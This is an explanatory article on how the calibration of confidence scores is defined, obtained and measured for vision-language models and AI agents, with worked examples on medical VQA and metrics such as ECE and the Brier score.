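# Calibration of confidence in visual question answering and AI agents

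## What does it mean for an AI system's confidence to be calibrated?

An AI system that answers a question or takes on a task can also give a number for how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if those numbers match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers in medicine and machine learning later adopted it. Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025) write in *Refine and Align* that confident wrong answers can do real harm in medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and aids for people with impaired vision.

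A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. One of its uses is visual question answering (VQA), which means answering written questions about an image. For the VQA-RAD dataset, for example, clinicians wrote and validated 3,515 questions about radiology images. A VLM might receive a chest X-ray with the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?" and return "yes" with a confidence of 0.8.

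An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or controlling a computer or robot. To fix a bug, for example, a coding agent reads files, edits code, runs the tests, and may edit the code again after seeing the results. An agent's trajectory is the record of its reasoning, tool calls, observations and actions.

### The score and the outcome it predicts

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that users interpret as the system's probability that its answer is right or its task will succeed. The score isn't guaranteed to be an accurate probability, but researchers can check it against outcomes, which they code as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

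For the X-ray question the outcome is whether "yes" is the correct answer. For an agent it is usually whether the whole task ends up solved. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) defines a coding agent's confidence as an estimate of the probability of success given the full trajectory, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets up the problem in the same way. An agent can also give a score partway through. In that case, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues, the score at step *t* should track

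$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t),$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history up to that step and *Y* is 1 if the run eventually succeeds. Earlier work asked for the probability that the current step is correct. The paper's objection is that a long task has many valid routes, so "correct step" has no clear meaning. This seems right: an agent can open the wrong file first and still fix the bug.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formal definition. In words rather than their symbols, a system is perfectly calibrated if

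$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

An AI system's confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, the share of answers given with confidence *p* that are right is *p*. A system can have a mean confidence equal to its accuracy without being calibrated, for example if its scores are 10 points too high on half its answers and 10 points too low on the other half. A system is overconfident if its confidence is on average higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is on average lower.

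No real system meets the definition exactly, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Exact calibration also couldn't be verified with finite data, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share the same score. Researchers therefore group answers with similar scores into bins and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin.

### Accuracy, discrimination and the single case

Calibration is different from accuracy. Pandey and colleagues tested four VLMs on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD. Phi-4-multimodal was the most accurate on ScienceQA, at 76%, but also had the largest calibration error, an average gap of 0.574 between confidence and accuracy. On VQA-RAD, it ranked third in accuracy, at 58%, but had the smallest calibration error, 0.134. When a system is right 76% of the time, its confidence can exceed its accuracy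 by at most 24 points on average, so most of the 57-point gap on ScienceQA must come from confidence that was too low. This result does not fit the paper's description of VLMs in general as overconfident.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Three imaginary systems, each right on 60 of 100 questions, show how a system can do well on calibration but poorly on discrimination, or the reverse.

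| System | Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | No | 1 |
| C | 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | Yes | 1 |

System A gives every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. This score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right, so someone with time to double-check 40 of A's answers would have to pick them at random. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example.

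System B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, since any cut-off between 90% and 95% divides them. But its mean confidence is 93% while its accuracy is 60%, and its answers at 90% are never right. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, notes that a model may discriminate perfectly while all its probabilities are too high or too low. Someone with a record of B's past answers can correct its scores by replacing 95% with 100% and 90% with 0%, which turns B into C. Such relabelling doesn't help A, because A gives every answer the same score.

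System C has both properties, but it is not a realistic target. *Doubly Optimized Calibrated Support Vector Machine (DOC-SVM)* points out that a model can have both properties perfectly only if all its predictions are exactly 0 or 1. If the scores completely separate right answers from wrong ones, the answers at any given score are all right or all wrong, so a calibrated score must be 1 or 0. On yes/no questions, C would not make sense, since a system with 0% confidence in "yes" should answer "no". A more attainable system gives 90% confidence on 50 of the 100 questions and gets 45 right, and gives 30% confidence on the other 50 and gets 15 right. It is calibrated and still 60% accurate, and its AUROC is about 0.81.

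Neither property determines how confident a system should be in a particular answer. Suppose A and the 90/30 system both answer the question about the X-ray, A at 60% and the other at 90%. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't determine which number is right for this patient. The outcome doesn't settle it either, because a right or wrong answer is compatible with both numbers. Real models also differ in this way. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models that estimate a person's risk of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Their AUROCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, but their predictions for the same individual varied widely, partly because their calibration differed.

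The average distance between confidence and outcome, measured case by case, cannot test calibration for single cases, because it can favour extreme scores over calibrated ones. Pandey and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier that gives a confidence of 0.9 for each of five patients and is right about three. The binned gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which they say understates the problem because the average per-patient distance is 0.42. But a classifier that gave all five patients the calibrated figure of 0.6 would have a larger average distance, 0.48.

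### Calibrated on which questions?

The probability in the definition is taken over a population of questions, so a system is calibrated only relative to that population. If System A were given harder questions, for example, its 60% confidence would be too high.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, behaves like System A, except that its constant confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested it on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a general VQA benchmark. Every answer fell in the top confidence bin, with a mean confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. On images from another dataset, COCO, the pattern reversed. The paper says the saturated scores may be partly an artefact of how it combined token probabilities over very short answers, so the result may describe the model combined with one scoring method rather than the model alone. Even so, no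 single confidence threshold worked across both tasks for either of the models it examined.

Findings about which kind of model is better calibrated may not hold across datasets either. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web images, and on four biomedical datasets of X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans. Convolutional networks, whether old or new in design, were better calibrated than transformers on all four biomedical datasets, but on ImageNet the convolutional ConvNeXt had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the Vision Transformer.

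A model can also be calibrated overall but not for a subgroup. Say a VLM gives 80% confidence on 1,000 scans, 800 of adults and 200 of children. It is right on 680 of the adult scans (85%) and 120 of the children's (60%). Its overall accuracy of 80% matches its stated confidence, but a paediatrician who relies on that figure will see twice as many errors as expected. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns of a similar problem in weather forecasting, where pooled results lean towards the most commonly sampled conditions. It recommends splitting the data into groups of similar cases, provided each group is still large enough to give reliable results.

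Choosing which groups to split by is partly a judgement. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a model in use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, defines calibration as agreement between a patient's predicted probability and the observed frequency "among all similar patients". The result of a check therefore depends on which patients count as similar. Two patients may be close in age but have different diagnoses, and a check by age group will miss a problem that depends on diagnosis.

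### How to read a reliability diagram

Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share of right answers on the vertical axis. Each point or bar represents a bin of answers with similar confidence. If a system gave 200 answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.85, and 130 were right, the point for that bin is at (0.85, 0.65).

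Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Confidence is too high at points below the diagonal, as in this example, and too low at points above it. The flatter the curve, the less the score distinguishes between answers. System A would appear as a single point on the diagonal, at 0.6. System B has two points, one slightly above the diagonal (confidence 0.95, accuracy 1) and one at the bottom (confidence 0.90, accuracy 0). B is therefore overconfident on average, even though its highest scores are slightly too low.

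Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. A large dip may come from five answers, while nearly all the rest are in one unremarkable bar at the right edge. A histogram of the scores alongside the diagram shows how the answers are distributed.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists worked on calibration long before it became a concern for neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned that scoring schemes tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed. He proposed a score based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, under which unbiased probabilities do best. He also compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained, and found that the two were related but the forecaster's scale needed adjustment. He noted that forecasts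 can match observed frequencies well without being useful, because the most useful forecasts are near 0 or 1.

In 1965, the US National Weather Service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on American programmes of this kind and concluded that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Forecasters get frequent feedback on similar cases, which presumably helps. Medical researchers were slower to check calibration. According to *Calibration*, systematic reviews of medical prediction models found that researchers assessed it far less often than discrimination.

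The turning point in machine learning was a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. Most of the other networks they tested, on images and on text, had gaps between 4% and 10%. They suspected that the growth in network size, among other changes, was responsible, but did not claim to have shown causation. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by raising the network's confidence.

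"Modern neural networks are overconfident" then became a stock phrase, but later findings have been mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the claim on newer image models. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) summarizes that paper as finding that current networks were calibrated, and notes that architectures, training methods and test datasets had all changed since 2017. Hekler and colleagues found that the newest classifiers they tested were *under*confident on ImageNet. These results all concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, so they provide little evidence about a VLM that writes its answer in words. Work on agents' uncertainty is newer still, and Lin and colleagues found almost none from before 2024.

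### What the number is for

The introduction to Guo and colleagues' paper describes two ways a deployed system can use its confidence. The first is to decide automatically whether to act or abstain, either by declining or by passing the case on. A self-driving car whose detection network is unsure about an obstacle should rely on its other sensors to decide whether to brake, and a diagnostic system with low confidence should hand over to a doctor. The second is to show the confidence to a person, who decides how far to trust the answer.

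These uses have different requirements. An automatic gate mainly needs discrimination, because its builder can tune the cut-off on past cases. A cut-off of 93% would perfectly separate System B's right answers from its wrong ones, whereas a gate using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on VQAv2 would let every answer through, including the 44.4% that were wrong. A person has no tuned cut-off and is likely to take the number at face value. A radiologist using System B, for example, would see "90%" beside every wrong answer.

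## Where does the confidence score come from, and what is it checked against?

An image classifier gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, and its confidence is the largest of these. A VLM writes its answer in words, so no single probability serves as its confidence. Researchers can get a score from it in several ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

Suppose a user gives a VLM a chest X-ray and asks, "Where is the opacity?" (an opacity is a pale patch where the lung should look dark). The VLM answers "left lower lobe".

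### Token probabilities

A VLM generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Say its probabilities for "left", "lower" and "lobe" were 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product, 0.68, is the probability that the model writes exactly this answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the answer's *T* tokens instead:

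$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

This gives 0.88 for the X-ray answer. Pandey and colleagues used it as the starting confidence for each of their VLMs.

The geometric mean removes the length penalty, but it is no longer the probability of any event, and predictable tokens raise it. If the model had written "The opacity is in the left lower lobe", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the five extra tokens, its confidence would have risen from 0.88 to 0.95 even though its claim was the same.

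Confidence is easier to score for yes/no questions. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, describe a score that adds up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", does the same for "no", and divides the "yes" total by the sum of the two. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option's letter can be used instead. Both scores measure the probability of an answer rather than of one particular wording, but neither works for free-form answers.

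### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence score. Byun and colleagues drew 20 samples. Suppose 13 of the 20 samples for the X-ray are "left lower lobe", one is "lower lobe of the left lung", four are "right lower lobe" and two are "left upper lobe". Counting identical strings gives a score of 13 out of 20, or 0.65. Grouping answers that mean the same thing gives 14 out of 20, or 0.70.

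If the most common answer appears in 70% of 20 samples, that share has a standard error of about 0.10. Byun and colleagues concluded from a simulation that 10 to 20 samples are enough for stable calibration estimates. But their simulation treats each question's observed share as the true one, so it ignores that chance tends to inflate the share of the most common answer in a small batch. With only one sample, for example, the share is always 1.

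Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how spread out the samples are across them: −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*, where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of samples in group *k*. It is 0 when all samples agree and 0.80 for the X-ray question. It can rank answers, but it can exceed 1, so checking its calibration requires mapping it to a probability first.

The grouping step can separate answers that mean the same thing or combine answers that conflict. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common grouping tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment models, which assess whether one sentence follows from another, gave a mean similarity of 0.29 to right answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." A general sentence encoder, which turns each text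 into a vector, gave 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Splitting a group lowers confidence, while merging groups can raise it. For example, agreement on the X-ray would rise to 0.90 if a tool grouped "left lower lobe" with "right lower lobe".

Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. They treated two right answers to the same question as a matching pair, and a right and a wrong answer as a non-matching pair. Replacing the usual tools with this encoder improved results in 120 of 126 settings across language models and VLMs. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest baseline. The training assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is not true of a question like "Name an organ visible in this scan".

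Even when answers are grouped well, how often they agree may not match how often they are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 paper, tested text models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It found this kind of score reliably calibrated only for base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and only when they answered briefly or in one sentence.

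### Asking the model, or training a probe

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the token "true" when a second query presents the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six text models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own.

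Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes out, usually as a percentage next to its answer. Byun and colleagues tried six prompts for it, including one that asks for the confidence in a separate query and one that threatens punishment for confident mistakes. Another asks for three guesses whose probabilities sum to 100%, which leaves no probability for any other answer. Some prompts ask for a phrase instead of a number, so the score depends partly on how the researchers convert phrases to numbers. Byun and colleagues convert their highest phrase, "almost certain", to 0.95, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues convert theirs, "very high", to 1. Byun and colleagues also warn that a written percentage may reflect how the model follows instructions more than how uncertain it is.

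A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes while generating an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. It needs training examples already marked right or wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used 20% of their records to fit probes for models that click on screens and the other 80% to test the probes. Because a probe learns from marked examples, it directly estimates the probability that an answer will be marked right, but it also learns any mistakes in the marking.

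Limited access to a model often narrows the choice of confidence methods. Kumar and colleagues compared 27 methods on open models but only eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they had no access to token probabilities or internal states.

| Source of confidence | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
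| Agreement among samples | Text output | 10–20 answers, plus grouping |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Verbalized confidence | Text output | A few tokens, or a second query |
| Probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | Almost none after training |

Sampling takes less computation than it might seem when answers are short. On open-ended medical questions, Byun and colleagues counted about 7 output tokens for a plain answer and 40 for an answer with a percentage, so 20 plain samples take about 144 tokens. If the model reasons step by step before each answer, 20 samples take about 2,900. Grouping the answers adds more computation, since 20 answers form 190 pairs to compare. Hoche and colleagues' encoder avoids most of that work by processing each answer once.

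### One answer, three numbers

The X-ray answer has a confidence of 0.88 from the geometric mean and 0.70 from agreement. Suppose the model also writes "95%" when asked for a percentage.

The model's probability of writing exactly "left lower lobe" is 0.68, and other wordings of the same answer bring the total to about 0.70. Nearly all of the 18-point difference between 0.88 and 0.70 comes from taking the cube root of 0.68, which gives a typical probability per token. The 0.70 estimates the chance that another sample from the same model would mean the same thing. Only the 95% is worded as the chance that the answer is right, but it is also generated text, and it need not match how often the model gives the same answer.

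None of the three scores depends on where the opacity actually is. On a standard chest X-ray, the patient's left side appears on the right of the picture. A model that confuses the patient's left with the picture's left could answer "left" in all 20 samples and be wrong every time. Whether any of these scores is calibrated therefore has to be tested, and the result depends on who or what marks the answers.

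### Deciding whether an answer is right

Exact match compares the answer with a reference, character by character or after simple clean-up. It suits yes/no questions but would reject "the left ventricular region" when the reference is "left ventricle". Multiple choice avoids this wording problem but makes lucky guesses common. With four options, the calibrated confidence for a blind guess is 0.25. Kumar and colleagues count a screen click as right if it lands inside the target's box.

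General VQA benchmarks often have several human answers per question. VQAv2 has ten, and in its simplest form the standard score for an answer that *n* of the ten people gave is

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right).$$

An answer that two people gave earns 0.67. Calibration is defined for answers that are either right or wrong, so this partial credit doesn't fit. Suppose a system gives 100 such answers, all with 67% confidence. If the researcher compares confidence with the average score, the system is perfectly calibrated. If only full credit counts as right, its accuracy is 0% and it is overconfident by 67 points. If any credit counts, its accuracy is 100% and it is underconfident by 33 points. A calibration figure on such a benchmark means little unless the researcher states which rule they used.

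Another language model now usually grades free-form answers. It receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and judges whether the two answers match. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Sixty-one used an automated judge, ranging from word-overlap measures to language models, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgements.

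Byun and colleagues checked their judge, a small model called Qwen3-4B. They had it and two larger models judge 500 answers, then had a human expert mark 125 of them, including all 55 on which the three models disagreed. This sample is harder than usual, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary answers, but it shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The last column assumes, for illustration, that mean confidence on these answers was 70%.

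| Marker | Marked right, of 125 | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 77 (62%) | 8 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 86 (69%) | 1 point |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 (51%) | 19 points |
| GPT-5 | 45 (36%) | 34 points |

As a judge, GPT-5 was often too strict. For example, it rejected "no disease" as a match for "none". Byun and colleagues preferred a judge that rarely accepts wrong answers, because rejecting some right ones only makes the evaluation more conservative. That is true for claims about accuracy, but a strict judge makes models look more overconfident, because every right answer it rejects widens the gap between confidence and measured accuracy.

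### How marking errors distort calibration

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the shift. If the true accuracy is θ, and the judge accepts a share *q*<sub>1</sub> of right answers and rejects a share *q*<sub>0</sub> of wrong ones, the expected measured accuracy is

$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

In their example, a lenient judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A system that is right half the time then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 60%. If its mean confidence is also 60%, it looks calibrated on average but is overconfident by 10 points.

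The same judge can also make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Answers at 30% confidence would appear to be right 48% of the time, and answers at 90% confidence 84% of the time. The reliability diagram becomes flatter, so low scores look too low and high scores look too high. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out only at 75% confidence.

If *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are known, the formula can be solved for θ. Lee and colleagues estimate *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> from answers that both people and the judge have marked. With this judge and a measured accuracy of 30%, they need about 200 such answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

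Correcting a whole reliability diagram this way assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates at every confidence level, which Ilia and Aziz give reason to doubt. They compared seven confidence measures on text questions, using both human and automated marking. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, verbalized confidence was the best measure, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human marking. Its AUROC averaged only 0.81 under the automated judges that agreed well with people. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC of the worst of the seven measures rose from 0.67 under human marking to 0.96 under poor judges. Answer length may be part of the reason, since earlier work found that it biases both confidence measures and judges. Researchers who want to correct for judge errors therefore need separate human marks for low-confidence and high-confidence answers.

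Human marks can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against a person measures agreement with that person, not with the truth. It offers a correction for known human error rates, which assumes that the person's and the judge's errors are independent given the true answer. That assumption seems doubtful when a blurred image misleads both.

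The reference answers may be wrong too. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, lists reference answers that are incorrect, incomplete or vague, and questions that leave out a necessary condition. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that some lists of accepted answers in TriviaQA mix right and wrong names.

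Reference errors like these lower measured accuracy most for the most confident answers. Suppose 10% of references are wrong, and the system's mistakes never match them. Of 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 900 are right but only 810 get marked right, so a calibrated system looks overconfident by 9 points. At 30% confidence, the gap is 3 points.

### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Sometimes better marking wouldn't help, because the question has no single right answer. Suppose a photo shows a red cup and a blue cup, and the question is "What colour is the cup?" If a VLM answers "red" in half its samples and "blue" in the other half, its confidence, measured by agreement among samples, is 0.5. The samples disagree because the question is ambiguous, not because the cups are hard to see. If either colour counts as right, the model is always right and badly underconfident. If only the colour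 of the cup the questioner had in mind counts, and the questioner was equally likely to mean either cup, 0.5 is calibrated.

People also find ambiguous questions harder to mark. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The markers' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on a set of ambiguous questions.

VizWiz, a dataset of photos and questions from blind people, includes many pictures that don't show what the person asked about. If someone asks for the expiry date on a carton and the date is out of frame, the best reply is that the photo doesn't show it. If a benchmark counts that reply as correct, the confidence attached to it is the probability that the question can't be answered from the photo. A benchmark can also leave such questions out, but then its calibration results don't cover them. A system that replies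 "3 May" with 2% confidence may be well calibrated, but it would help the person more by telling them to take another photo.

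## Which metrics measure calibration, and what does each miss?

Calibration metrics use each answer's confidence score *c<sub>i</sub>* and its outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, coded 1 or 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most current benchmarks already provide what is needed, so researchers could start reporting calibration immediately. Researchers would still have to choose a metric, and that choice can reverse a conclusion.

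Pandey and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier that gives each of five scans a confidence of 0.9 and is right about three. The example is small enough to score by hand, once at 0.9 and once at the calibrated confidence of 0.6.

### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common metric. The researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width, and puts each answer in the bin that contains its confidence score. In each bin *B<sub>m</sub>*, the gap is the difference between accuracy and mean confidence. ECE is the average gap over all *n* answers:

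$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) runs from 0 (best) to 1. The five scans all fall in one bin, with an accuracy of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, so their ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30. If the confidence were 0.6, the ECE would be 0.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A classifier that gave the five scans 0.3 each would also have an ECE of 0.30, though it would be underconfident. Mean confidence minus accuracy shows the direction, because it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of this difference, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. Byun and colleagues report a difference of 0.338 and an ECE of 0.340 for the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B on medical questions, so almost all of its measured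 calibration error is overconfidence.

An average can also hide a large gap that affects few answers. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

MCE has the same range, and for the five scans it is again 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters most. But the worst bin often contains very few answers. If a bin holds only one answer, and that answer is wrong at 85% confidence, MCE is at least 0.85, however well calibrated the other thousand answers are. *h-calibration* (2025), a paper on recalibrating classifiers, leaves MCE out of its evaluation for this reason.

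Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. With *R* such bins, a plain average is enough:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(B_r) - \text{conf}(B_r)\bigr|$$

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced ACE to focus on the scores that a model actually gives. ACE runs from 0 to 1. The paper's formula also averages over all class labels, which makes no difference when each answer has only one confidence score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists "equal-mass ECE" as another name for ACE.

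ACE can also stand for *average* calibration error, as it does in *h-calibration*, where it is an unweighted average over bins of equal width. Suppose 990 answers fall in a bin with a gap of 0.02 and 10 fall in a bin with a gap of 0.50. ECE is about 0.025, but the unweighted average is 0.26. ACE figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same formula.

Even with consistent definitions, the metrics can give very different values for the same answers. Pandey and colleagues report an ECE of 0.375, an ACE of 0.208 and an MCE of 0.818 for the VLM Gemma 3 4B on the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD.

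Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

It also runs from 0 to 1 but gives large gaps more weight. With the same bins, it is never lower than ECE, and it equals ECE when all the gaps are the same size, as with the five scans.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* lists RMS calibration error next to accuracy. The top entry is more accurate than the next (54.8% versus 46.5%) but much worse calibrated, with an error of 39 points versus 20. Accuracy limits how large the error from overconfidence can get. A system that claimed 100% confidence on every question would have an error of about 45 points at the top entry's accuracy, but over 90 points at an accuracy below 10%, which was typical when the benchmark first appeared. Scale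 Labs found errors above 80 points at that time. Part of the fall since then would have happened even if systems had kept claiming near-certainty.

### Scoring answers one at a time

A user may care less about the average gap than about how sure a system sounds when it is wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measure this with the mean confidence on incorrect predictions. If *W* is the set of wrong answers,

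$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} c_i$$

The metric runs from 0 to 1. For the five scans it is 0.9, or 0.6 if the classifier reports 0.6 confidence each time. Even perfect calibration doesn't bring it to 0. Because the metric ignores right answers, a system can reach 0 by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

Comparing systems can also mislead, because each system gets different questions wrong. A strong system's mistakes may be on subtle questions where high confidence is easier to excuse. Xuan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing three versions of a system only on questions that all three got wrong.

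Another option is to take the distance between confidence and outcome for every answer, right or wrong, and average it:

$$\text{absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i - c_i|$$

This metric ranges from 0 to 1. The three right answers contribute 0.1 each and the two wrong ones 0.9 each, so the average gap for the five scans is 0.42. Pandey and colleagues call the metric "upper bound calibration error" and also base a training loss on it. They prefer it to ECE because ECE's bins mix confident mistakes with confident successes.

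The mean absolute gap between confidence and correctness (scored 0 or 1) is an upper bound on expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE averages within each bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Reducing the gap does not necessarily reduce ECE. If a classifier with 60% accuracy raises its confidence on every answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the gap falls from 0.48 to 0.42 while ECE rises from 0 to 0.30.

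To see why, suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the system reports a confidence of *c*. The distance is 1 − *c* if the answer is right and *c* if it is wrong, so the expected distance is

$$q(1-c) + (1-q)c = q + (1-2q)\,c.$$

This is a straight line in *c*, so its lowest point is at one end. When *q* is 0.6, the line falls from 0.60 at *c* = 0 to 0.40 at *c* = 1, so a system with a 60% chance of being right would do best by reporting 100% confidence. When *q* is below 0.5, it would do best by reporting 0%. When *q* is exactly 0.5, the reported confidence makes no difference.

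A scoring rule is proper if the expected score is best when the forecaster reports its true probability, and *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. The absolute gap between confidence and outcome is not proper, because it is best for a system that is always certain. A low gap is therefore not evidence of calibration.

### The Brier score and log loss

Squaring the distance removes the problem. The Brier score is

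$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

It ranges from 0 (best) to 1. Brier's original version summed over all possible outcomes and so gives twice this value for right/wrong outcomes, which can cause confusion when figures come from different fields. For an answer with probability *q* of being right, the expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The Brier score is strictly proper because *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on what the system reports, and the squared term is 0 only when *c* = *q*. For the five scans, the score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33, and it falls to 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6.

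The score splits into three parts. Group the answers by confidence, and let group *k* hold *n<sub>k</sub>* answers with confidence *c<sub>k</sub>* and accuracy *a<sub>k</sub>*. If *a* is the overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

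The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error, and lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs greatly between groups, meaning that the scores separate easier cases from harder ones. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right. The split is exact if all answers in a group share the same score; otherwise, some small terms remain.

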